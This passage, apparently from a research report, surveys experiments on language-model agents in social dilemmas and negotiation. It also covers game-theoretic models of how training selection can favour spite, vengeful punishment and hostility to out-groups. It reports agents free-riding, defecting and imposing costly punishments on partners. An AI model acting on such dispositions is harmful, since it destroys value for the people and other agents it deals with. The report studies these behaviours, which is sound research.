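Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models on this game and three other dilemmas. In single rounds, all six always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. They cooperated more when the same players met repeatedly, and most when the players could sign a contract or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. An investigator who had run only the single rounds could have concluded that the models were biased against cooperation, when they were competently maximising their own payoffs.

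Some situations can separate the two, and some cannot:

| Situation | Agent that maximises its own points | Agent biased against cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Single Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Defects |
| Last round of a game whose length both players know | Defects | Defects |
| Harmony game | Cooperates | May defect |
| Repeated game, likely to continue, with a partner who returns cooperation | Cooperates | Defects too often |
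| Binding contract that leaves both sides better off | Signs | May refuse |

The last round can also reveal why a model cooperated earlier. De Melo and colleagues paired models with a scripted partner that rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. In the last of 20 rounds, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with this partner and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise took the partner's facial expression into account. If the goal is to earn points for the agent itself, Claude makes the mistake here of being too generous.

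Scripted partners are useful because every model faces the same behaviour. Across all rounds, the three newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with the generous partner and 17.7% with one programmed to exploit them, so they responded to how the partner played. They also cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with partners of bad reputation, although the scripts were the same. Reputation is useful information in the first round, but a model that still relies on it after many rounds that contradict it is ignoring better evidence.

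*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents on the same team cooperated less well when the prompt revealed which family of models their partner belonged to. The experiments included false and neutral labels as controls. If a false label reduces cooperation as much as a true one, the label is causing the drop rather than the way the partner writes.

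### Neutral controls and uncertainty

Each prompt that might trigger a bias should be paired with a neutral prompt that differs from it in only one respect. In the earlier comparison, for example, the buyer chose the 80:20 split in one case and a lottery produced it in the other. The amounts, names and order of the options should be the same within each pair but vary between pairs.

The investigator then has to decide whether a difference could be chance. For a cooperation rate p in n independent games, the usual 95% margin is

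margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model cooperates in 60% of 200 games, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 54% or 66%. A comparison between two rates is less certain because both have a margin of error. If the model cooperates in 60% of 200 neutral games and 50% of 200 other games, the 10-point difference has a margin of almost 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

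Rounds of the same game are not independent, since one early defection can reduce cooperation in all the rounds that follow. If a game has m rounds and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n decisions are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty games of ten rounds give 200 decisions, but with ρ = 0.5 these are equivalent to about 36, and the margin of error grows from 7 percentage points to 16. Han and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole games instead of single decisions when they calculated their uncertainty.

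A perfect score needs a margin of error too. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent games, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. De Melo and colleagues ran 18 harmony games with each of the newer models, so a model that made no mistakes could still have a true failure rate of up to about one game in six.

### How cooperative current models are

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but every model scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

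Differences in opponents may explain part of this spread. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies, whereas nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often with more cooperative partners. But the choice of opponents cannot explain most of the difference between the extremes, because after a partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

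GPT-5 Nano's play is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize points. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Tit-for-tat, one of the fixed strategies, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Always defecting against it earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 27 + 5 = 32. The model was not told which strategy it faced, but it could have tested this by cooperating once, which loses only one point against a partner who always defects. Its play is better evidence of a bias than any number of defections in single-round games, although Affonso did not run the planned variations in framing at scale.

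A model's cooperation rate can differ greatly between tests. *GT-HarmBench*, by Cobben and colleagues, measured how often models chose the action that was best for total welfare in Prisoner's Dilemma stories about dangers such as arms races. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 9% of the stories, though it had cooperated 56.2% of the time in Affonso's tests. GPT-5 Nano did so in 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%.

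Cobben and colleagues report that models missed the socially best action in 39% of all their stories. Missing that action is a failure by the standard of total welfare, but it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. In one story, for example, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons, and a model that serves the minister's country may have a reason to advise against limits.

The Stag Hunt stories are more revealing, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator in that game. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85% of them and GPT-5.2 in 31%. Both models chose correctly in every story without a conflict of interest, so a general misunderstanding is unlikely. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + p, so cooperating earns more only if p is above one half. A model that expects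 its partner to defect is therefore right to defect too, and the investigator has to ask the model how likely its partner is to cooperate and compare the answer with how often partners do. If the model underestimates how often partners cooperate, the fault is a false belief.

Many models cooperate more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with earlier data from human players. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon in more than 87%. Only Phi cooperated clearly less than people, and only with a fixed partner.

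The models had instructions to maximise their points, so cooperating with constantly changing partners was probably an error towards generosity. The prompt also described them as human, which may have changed their play. Each condition consisted of 100 consecutive rounds, which provide much less evidence than 100 independent observations.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Two studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning can make language models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran 100 single-round games for each model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 games, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, cooperated in 16. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96, and its reasoning version in 3. Other model families fit this pattern less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated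 in 100 games without extended thinking and in 96 with it, and DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning stage, cooperated in only 3.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Differences between models therefore can't be the only cause of lower cooperation. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the procedure may have given it a goal as well as making it reason more.

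In a single round, o1 maximizes its own points by defecting, but its choices over repeated rounds are harder to justify. In a ten-round public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 agents rose.

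In the second study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds whether to join a group whose members could reward and fine one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, and o1-mini contributed 5.4. Human players had contributed 18.3 in the experiment the game was modelled on. The prompts deliberately gave the models no goal, so a low contribution alone does not count as a bias.

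One result in that study would be a failure under almost any goal, but the cooperation rate alone would not reveal it. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed more than at lower ones (12.6 tokens, against 9.3 at the lowest) but earned only 37 tokens a round. If nobody had contributed, rewarded or fined anyone, each agent would have received 40. Contributions increase the group's total and rewards leave it unchanged, so the loss must have come from fines, each of which cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

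In newer models, reasoning seems to make behavior follow the incentives more closely, rather than simply making the models more selfish. It lowers cooperation when defection is more rewarding and raises it when cooperation is. In *CoopEval*'s single rounds, both reasoning and non-reasoning models defected, while the reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated readily with a generous partner. The evidence is indirect, since newer models also differ from older ones in their training data and size.

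### How memory changes the result

The amount of history in the prompt can change a model's apparent disposition. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to aim for long-term reward and told them that another round was very likely, typically with a probability of 99%. As calculated above, such odds strongly favour cooperating with a partner who reciprocates.

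The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew beyond a few rounds. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 20.6% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at or above 95%.

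To test whether long prompts reduced cooperation by confusing the models, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the decline depended on the history's content, not its length. The models may still have been responding sensibly to partners who really had defected often. In another test, one agent saw 80 past rounds and its partner saw only two. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 points less than its partner in the same trust game.

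Explicit reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but cooperated only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first about the same 80 rounds. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. All the examples came from the public goods game, but cooperation rose in the other three games too. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly from the answers rather than the reasoning.

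### Negotiation

To see whether an agent finds deals that suit both sides, researchers let agents bargain in ordinary language, because a game with two moves cannot show this.

One bias found in trained models is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model haggled over the price of a single item. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round figure of 50. These correlations may overstate anchoring, because the same seller chose the opening offer and did the bargaining. Setting the first offer at random would separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the seller. When only the price is being negotiated, anchoring changes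 how much each side gains but not the total, unless the talks fail.

When a negotiation covers several terms, anchoring can leave both sides worse off. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own private priorities. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per condition.

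Sellers who received the buyer's priorities ended up worse off than sellers who did not, while their buyers did better. A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about delivery can offer a faster date in return for a better price. The agents identified the other side's priorities early and correctly in their written reasoning, but then made concessions on those points without asking for enough in return. The final terms followed the first price mentioned more closely than they followed the agents' own priorities. When both sides had the information, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal deal counts as 1. Making the agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not produce more efficient deals.

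These agents had accurate beliefs about each other but failed to act on them, so more information about the other side would not have solved the problem. The outcome still resembles the fixed-pie error, because both sides miss a trade that would have helped them.

### Human biases that researchers have barely tested in models

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites Bazerman and Neale's 1992 survey of biases in human negotiators, which covers anchoring, the fixed-pie error and reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it). Researchers have often studied anchoring in models but have done very little work on the other two. A test for reactive devaluation could attribute a proposal to the opponent in one prompt and to a neutral mediator in an otherwise identical prompt. A test for the fixed-pie error could ask an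 agent that hasn't been told the other side's priorities to estimate them before the talks and again after several offers, to see whether the estimates improve.

Researchers have also done little to test models directly for self-serving judgements of fairness or for the zero-sum predictions that Meegan found in students. Both experiments would be easy to adapt, but they would need new cases and wording, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the originals.

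There is more work on group favouritism. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites several studies from the same year that report human-like favouritism in language-model agents, even when the groups are arbitrary. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the standard task, in which the experimenter assigns participants to meaningless groups and asks them to divide resources between a member of each group. Adding a recipient with no group label would help to distinguish favouritism towards one's own group from hostility towards the other.

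Evidence about punishment is less stable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that some models punished high contributors more than low ones in a public goods game. They did so from the first round, before anyone had been fined, so retaliation cannot explain it. But the pattern reversed in models of other sizes and changed considerably with the wording of the prompt, so it is weak evidence of a disposition. Few experiments have varied whether a model's punishment can still deter anyone.

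## How selection can favour spite and vengefulness

Behavioural tests can show that a model gives up joint gains, but not how it came to do so. Copying people is the obvious explanation, but spite can also survive selection. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) describes a large body of theory in which altruism, spite, envy and overconfidence can all survive competition. This differs from what economists have long argued, that markets drive out firms that fail to maximise their profits. By that argument, a training process that keeps high scorers should drop an agent that throws away $20. Whether spite survives depends on how the process compares agents and whether other agents can react to an agent's preferences.

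### Scoring agents against their rivals

Biologists define spite by an act's effects. According to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, an act is spiteful if it hurts the individual that performs it in order to hurt somebody else more. A seller who gives up $20 to deny a buyer $80 acts spitefully by this definition, whatever their motive.

Suppose that an agent can pay c points to cost one of its N − 1 rivals h points. Its own score falls by c and its rivals' average falls by h / (N − 1), so its lead over that average changes by

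change in lead = h / (N − 1) − c

If training keeps the agents with the largest leads, the harm pays whenever h / (N − 1) exceeds c. With c = 1 and h = 8, the results are:

| Agents compared (N) | Change in own score | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | +7 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 21 | −1 | −0.6 |

Under absolute scoring only the middle column counts, so the harm never pays.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1970 how evolution can favour harming others. By Hamilton's rule, a trait spreads if r × B exceeds c, where B is the benefit to the recipient and r is the recipient's relatedness to the actor, measured against the population average. Harm is a negative benefit, so a harmful trait can spread only if r is also negative, meaning that the victim is less similar to the actor than average. In a finite population, r is slightly negative, on average, for everyone except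 the actor. This is because the actor's relatedness to itself is 1 and relatedness averages zero over the whole population, including the actor, so its average relatedness to the others is −1 / (N − 1). Substituting this for r and −h for B gives h / (N − 1) > c, the same condition as before.

*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* describes the effect as an anticorrelation found in every finite population. In a group of five with one spiteful member, that member never meets a spiteful partner, while the other four each meet the spiteful member in a quarter of their encounters.

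In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, it does better than any rare alternative. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that in a finite population, a player using such a strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors', and does so more strongly in smaller populations.

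An agent that maximises its lead over N − 1 rivals in effect subtracts from its own payoff a fraction s = 1 / (N − 1) of every dollar that a rival gets. This is the same s as in the earlier formula for general spite, where the seller's agent refused the 80:20 split if s was above 0.25. An agent that maximises its lead will therefore refuse that split if it has three or fewer rivals, counting the buyer.

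The same pressure can lead players to fight when they could have made a deal. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either accept a peaceful division or fight. They found that players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that ordinary payoff-maximisers would accept.

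Suppose two countries dispute 100 units of territory, and a war would destroy 20 units and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. A country that cares only about its own share expects 40 units from a war, so any split from 40:60 to 60:40 keeps the peace. If each country cares only about its lead over the other, war gives each an expected lead of zero, so only an equal split keeps the peace. If they compare themselves within a group of five countries, any split from 44:56 to 56:44 keeps the peace.

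Training may compare agents within a group much smaller than the population. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard equation for evolution in a large population rules out spite, and propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. If a thousand agents play in pairs and training keeps the winner of each pair, then N is 2. The scoring in *GameSmith* also compared two players, giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

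Keeping only the top scorer creates a different incentive, because then the leader's score matters more than the average. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can then improve its chance of finishing first by harming the others. For example, an agent might be second out of 21, five points behind the leader. If it gives up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 8, it loses 0.6 points relative to the average of its rivals, but it moves two points ahead of the former leader and wins as long as nobody else overtakes it.

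The harm is a sound choice by the standard of such a contest, but it becomes a bias when the agent keeps the habit in a job where its goal is to earn money. Changing how a developer scores agents should weaken this pressure, but selection can still favour spite in other ways.

### Spite as a commitment

Spite can spread even where training counts only an agent's own score, if it changes how others behave. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Alger (2022) reviews in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. Agents in these models inherit preferences rather than fixed moves. They act to satisfy those preferences, and selection favours the preferences whose holders receive the highest payoffs. An agent's preferences can therefore differ from the payoffs that determine selection.

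In a simple case, two agents draw on a shared resource, such as a fishing ground. Agent i takes an amount x_i, and whatever either agent takes lowers the value of every unit:

payoff_i = x_i(1 − x_i − x_j)

Each agent may also care about the other's payoff:

utility_i = payoff_i + a_i × payoff_j

An agent with a = 0 is selfish, one with a positive a is altruistic, and one with a negative a is spiteful. To find the amount that maximises an agent's utility, set the derivative with respect to x_i to zero:

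x_i = (1 − (1 + a_i)x_j) / 2

If the agents can see each other's preferences, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of amounts at which neither agent would want to change its own. Two selfish agents each take 1/3 and earn 1/9 (about 0.111). If they cooperated fully, each would take only 1/4 and earn 1/8 (0.125).

Now suppose that a spiteful agent with a = −1/3 enters a population of selfish ones:

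| Pair | Amounts taken | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| Spiteful and selfish | 0.400 and 0.300 | 0.120 and 0.090 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.094 and 0.094 |

While spiteful agents are rare, nearly all their partners are selfish, so they earn 0.120 while selfish agents earn 0.111, and spite spreads. Once nearly everyone is spiteful, agents earn 3/32 (about 0.094), less than the selfish population earned. A selfish newcomer would earn only 0.090, so selfishness cannot spread again. These payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma given earlier, with selfishness in place of cooperation and spite in place of defection. Greed (0.009) and fear (0.004) are both positive, so the competition between preferences is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

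Heifetz and colleagues explain the result by separating a direct effect from an indirect one. If the selfish partner went on taking 1/3, the spiteful agent would earn only 0.107 by taking 0.4, less than it would earn by being selfish. But the partner anticipates the larger catch and cuts its own to 0.3, which raises the spiteful agent's payoff to 0.120. A small bias moves the agent only slightly away from its best choice, so the direct loss is negligible, but the gain from the partner's reaction may not be. In a companion paper, the same economists showed that in almost every game, some degree of almost any such bias benefits its holder.

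Selection stops at a = −1/3 because stronger spite lowers an agent's own earnings too much once its partners are spiteful too. An agent with a = −1 takes half the resource whatever its partner does. It earns 1/8 against a selfish partner, but two such agents use up the whole value of the resource and earn nothing.

A population that would stay at −1/3 once there might never reach it. Heifetz and colleagues gave conditions under which it does. In games that meet these conditions, a population that starts with a full range of types converges on a single type under any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster.

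The advantage can be tiny, however. In another fishing example from Alger, where the two agents interfere less with each other, a spiteful newcomer gets 16.02 and the selfish residents get 16. Chance variation in training scores could easily outweigh that difference.

In bargaining, a readiness to refuse can work as a commitment in the same way. If a seller subtracts s of every dollar the buyer gets, the least it will accept from a gain of $100 is

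smallest acceptable offer = 100s / (1 + s)

The lowest offer the seller will accept is about $33 when s, the seller's level of spite, is 0.5, and $50 when s is 1. A selfish buyer that can see s offers just that amount, so a more spiteful seller earns more and never has to refuse.

Selection could favour vengefulness over general spite when agents act sometimes as sellers and sometimes as buyers. Two generally spiteful agents with s above 1 can never agree, because the least either would accept as a seller is more than the other would pay as a buyer. A vengeful agent becomes spiteful only when it receives an unfair offer. As a seller it can be just as demanding, but as a buyer it has no grudge against a seller that has done nothing wrong, so the deal goes through.

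### When selection favours altruism instead

The fishing example favours spite because the agents' choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that the more one agent takes, the less the other gains by taking more. The same is true in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by not swerving. Choices are strategic complements when more effort by one agent increases what the other gains from effort, as in a hunt that needs two people.

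One formula covers both cases:

payoff_i = x_i(1 − x_i + k × x_j)

Here k is the effect of the partner's action. It is −1 in the fishing example, negative for substitutes in general, and positive for complements. For values of k between −1 and 1, and for the fishing case, the stable preference is

a = k / (2 − k)

With k = 1/2, this gives a = +1/3. A visibly altruistic agent works harder, which leads its partner to work harder too, and the altruist gains more from its partner's extra effort than it loses through its own. Agents in a population of such altruists earn 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 in a selfish population and 0.5 under full cooperation.

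Bester and Güth (1998) first studied this family of preferences in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and found that the outcome depends on whether choices are complements or substitutes. They considered only values of a from 0 to 1, which excluded spite. Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to negative values in separate papers in 2000.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes these results in terms of whether agents' actions help or harm each other. This works in this family of games because k determines both whether an action helps and whether the actions are complements. In other games, actions that help may not be complements, and the results then depend on whether the actions are complements or substitutes. An altruist changes its action in whichever direction helps its partner. The partner's action then moves in the direction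 that helps the altruist if the actions are complements, and in the opposite direction if they are substitutes.

In *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, Cheikbossian and Peña (2026) found that selection can favour malevolence, a negative weight on others' payoffs, even when each player's effort benefits the whole group. This happens when one player's effort can easily replace another's. The malevolent player contributes less, its partners contribute more to make up for it, and it saves more in effort than it loses in the public good. In one two-player example, the weight on the partner's payoff settles at about +0.17 when efforts are fairly complementary and at −0.25 when they are less complementary. An investigator therefore can't assume that a task in which agents help one another will produce cooperative preferences.

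Larger groups weaken the effect, because one member's preferences have less influence on what the others do. In another of the paper's examples, selection pulls the weight towards −0.52 in groups of two but only towards −0.20 in groups of four. When one member's effort can very easily replace another's, the population can split into types with different preferences that coexist. A developer who tested one agent from such a population could be misled about the rest.

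Relative scoring can undo the advantage of altruism even in teamwork. When k is 1/2 and an altruist with a = 1/3 meets a selfish partner, the altruist earns 0.446 and its partner earns 0.465. Altruists still spread under absolute scoring, because 0.446 is more than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn with each other. But a process that kept the better scorer of each pair would drop the altruist from every such pair.

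### Whether others can see the preference

Spite works as a commitment only if partners respond to it. Suppose nobody in the fishing example can see anyone else's preferences. The selfish agents go on taking 1/3, since nearly everyone they meet is selfish. A spiteful newcomer with a = −1/3 then takes 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 that selfish agents earn with each other, so selection removes it. Even a population that was already spiteful would not last, because a selfish newcomer would earn 0.098 while the residents earned 0.094.

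Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved more generally that when players in a two-player game can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its real payoffs, so no player could earn more by changing only its own move. Hidden preferences therefore remove the advantage of spite as a commitment, but not the pressure from relative scoring. Alger notes that in small populations, selfish preferences can be unstable even when preferences are hidden.

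Dekel and colleagues found that when players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The fishing example gives a different result because it allows only a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, whereas Dekel and colleagues allow a much wider range of preferences. Within that range, an agent could take 3/8 when it meets one of the spiteful residents, as they do, but only 1/4 when it meets its own kind. It would do as well against the residents as they do, and better with its own kind, so it could spread. Visible preferences can therefore help spite become established or help cooperators displace it, depending on how finely agents can adjust to whom they meet.

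Selection can favour spite even when partners see a player's preferences only some of the time. In the fishing example, the newcomer with a = −1/3 has an advantage if partners see its preferences in more than about 26% of encounters. Milder spite needs less visibility, and a newcomer with a = −0.05 has an advantage even if partners see its preferences in only 10% of encounters. Heifetz and colleagues also showed that selection need not favour payoff-maximising behaviour when players observe preferences imperfectly.

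How much a signal reveals about a player's preferences may matter more than how often players receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, discusses Dekel and colleagues' surprising result that a signal that fully reveals a player's preferences can unsettle an otherwise stable equilibrium, even if players receive it very rarely. Pardo showed that an almost uninformative signal does not have this effect, however often players receive it.

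An AI agent's dispositions could be unusually easy to observe. If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, make it thousands of low offers, and find the point at which it refuses. Even without the weights, every copy of a model starts with the same dispositions, so a buyer's experience with one copy is evidence about the others. But each customer can give its agent private instructions, and an agent may be able to fake a disposition. If agents that aren't spiteful can pass as spiteful, they receive the same generous offers without giving up anything by refusing low ones, and partners have less reason to believe that an agent that seems spiteful really is.

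Partners may not need to inspect the software. Heifetz and colleagues note that players can reach the equilibrium by replying to each other's previous moves, even if they know nothing about each other's preferences at first. In the fishing example, suppose a spiteful agent and a selfish one both begin by taking 1/3 and then take turns adjusting. The spiteful agent goes up to 0.389, its partner drops to 0.306, the spiteful agent goes up to 0.398, and its partner drops to 0.301. After two adjustments each, they have almost reached the amounts they would have chosen if their preferences had been visible from the start.

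To decide whether an agent's spite could have begun as a commitment, an investigator should find out whether its training partners could respond to that spite. Partners that learn or adapt over many rounds could have rewarded a known readiness to refuse, but partners that follow a fixed script could not, nor could strangers in single rounds who knew nothing about the agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise expects training to produce preferences about other agents' preferences more readily where agents can observe them.

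It also matters whom an agent meets in training. If a rare spiteful type often meets its own copies, it suffers from its own spite. In the fishing example with visible preferences, the newcomers lose their advantage once more than about 34% of their encounters are with one another. In an evolution strategy, this share depends on how the developer scores each altered copy of the model. All of the copy's encounters are with its own kind if it plays against itself, and none are if it plays against the unaltered model.

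According to Alger's review, when agents tend to meet their own type but cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours those that care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would earn if their partner acted as they do. The more often a rare type meets itself, the more weight the favoured agents give to the second concern.

### Conflict between groups

Competition between groups can favour hostility to outsiders even if it costs the hostile individual. Suppose that two groups of ten compete for a prize worth 20 points to each member of the winning group. Any member can fight, which costs the fighter 1 point and raises its group's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Fighting then has these effects:

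- The fighter gains 0.8 points on average from the better chance of winning, which does not cover the cost.
- The fighter's nine companions gain 7.2 points between them.
- The members of the other group lose 8 points between them.

When groups fight, selfish members who stay out do better than the members of their own group who fight. But if the winning group replaces the losing one, fighters can spread, because groups with more of them win more often. Choi and Bowles (2007) used this reasoning to explain how altruism towards one's own group could have evolved together with hostility to outsiders. In their account, neither trait would have survived alone, but together they led groups into conflicts, and groups with many members who had both traits tended to win.

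Altruism towards companions and spite towards outsiders lead to the same act in such a conflict. If a fighter gives weight a to its companions' gains and weight s to outsiders' losses, it fights when

0.8 + 7.2a + 8s > 1

In a 2012 model of conflict between groups, Konrad and Morath found a whole set of stable combinations of altruism within the group and spite towards outsiders, in which more altruism makes up for less spite. Either one is enough on its own at a level of 0.03. An agent that fights hard for its team may therefore have no hostility towards anyone. To test for spite, an investigator would have to remove the benefit to the team and see whether the agent still gives up some of its own reward to harm outsiders.

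Selection can also favour spite in a large population if agents can recognise outsiders. Suppose that 100 agents consist of 50 copies each of two models, and the developer keeps the model with the higher average score. If one copy gives up 1 point to take 8 points away from a copy of the other model, its own model's average falls by 0.02 points and the other's by 0.16. When the two groups are the same size, selection favours such harm whenever the victim loses more than the attacker, however many agents there are. If the developer instead scored all 100 agents individually, the attacker would still lose 1 point but would lower the average of its 99 competitors by only about 0.08 points.

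Selection favours spite in this way only if all copies of the model share the habit. If copies can change separately, a copy that lets the others do the harming scores better than they do, so selection within the group works against spite.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could select for spite towards out-groups if agents belong to groups and either compete for scarce resources or are scored against other groups. Agents' ability to recognise their own type may matter even when teams are not competing. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) found that spite in a simulated ultimatum game abruptly becomes common once prejudice passes a threshold.

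### Punishments that never happen in training

A harsh punishment can survive selection without bringing any advantage. In *CoopEval*'s repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points a round, mutual defection gives each 1, and there is a 99% chance of another round. One agent might respond to a partner's defection by defecting forever, a policy game theorists call grim trigger. Another might defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. Either threat is enough to deter defection, because a defector gains 1 point but loses an average of 1.97 over two rounds of punishment.

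If each agent plays copies of itself and nobody defects, both earn an average of 200 points, so selection cannot favour one over the other, whether the scoring is absolute or relative. Their scores differ only if someone defects. A single defection lowers each side's score by about 99 points on average under grim trigger, and by about 2 under the milder policy.

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it directly adjusts only the moves that a model makes in training. If partners never defect, training never scores the model's reply to defection, although adjustments made for other situations may change that reply by accident.

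If each round of cooperation carried a 1% chance of an accident that set off the punishment, grim trigger would earn about 150 points on average and the milder policy about 198, ignoring any points lost in the accident itself. Selection would then favour the milder policy. Harsh punishments are therefore most likely to survive where training is free of such accidents and cooperation settles early. Before cooperation settles, defections are common, and a harsh punishment may benefit the agent that uses it by teaching its partners to cooperate.

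When selection does not determine how harsh a punishment is, chance could. Simplicity could also play a part, since the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a plain wish to punish may be easier to learn in training than a policy of working out what each punishment would achieve. A language model also starts with whatever it learned from human text about how people respond to betrayal. If nothing in its later training triggers that response, competition may leave inherited vengefulness in place without having produced it.

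Selection can fail to remove refusals in bargaining in the same way. If all the buyers in training can see that a seller will refuse anything below $50, they all offer $50, and the seller's readiness to refuse never costs it anything. After deployment, the seller may meet a buyer that knows nothing about it and offers $20. The seller refuses, and the two sides lose the whole $100.

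## What selection has produced in artificial populations

In theory, selection can favour spite and hostility to outsiders. Researchers have looked for these traits in populations of simple simulated agents, which have never seen human text and so can't have copied them from people. But the people who write a simulation decide which traits can vary, and that choice can largely determine the result.

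### Prejudice that spreads by copying

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated 100 agents that could help one another. For every point the recipient gained, the donor lost 0.7. The two might never meet again, so the donor could benefit only by improving its reputation, which could lead others to help it.

Each agent belonged permanently to one of five sub-populations and also had a level of prejudice, α, between 0 and 1. It treated as outsiders all agents that differed from it in either respect. Before deciding whether to help an outsider, it discounted the outsider's reputation:

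discounted reputation = reputation × (1 − α)

Reputations ran from −5 to +5, and the rule that came to dominate was to help anyone whose reputation was at least as high as one's own. An unprejudiced agent with a reputation of 3 therefore helps an outsider with a reputation of 4. A prejudiced agent with the same reputation and α = 0.5 counts the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. Its own group considers the refusal justified, so it keeps its standing there, but its reputation in the wider population falls.

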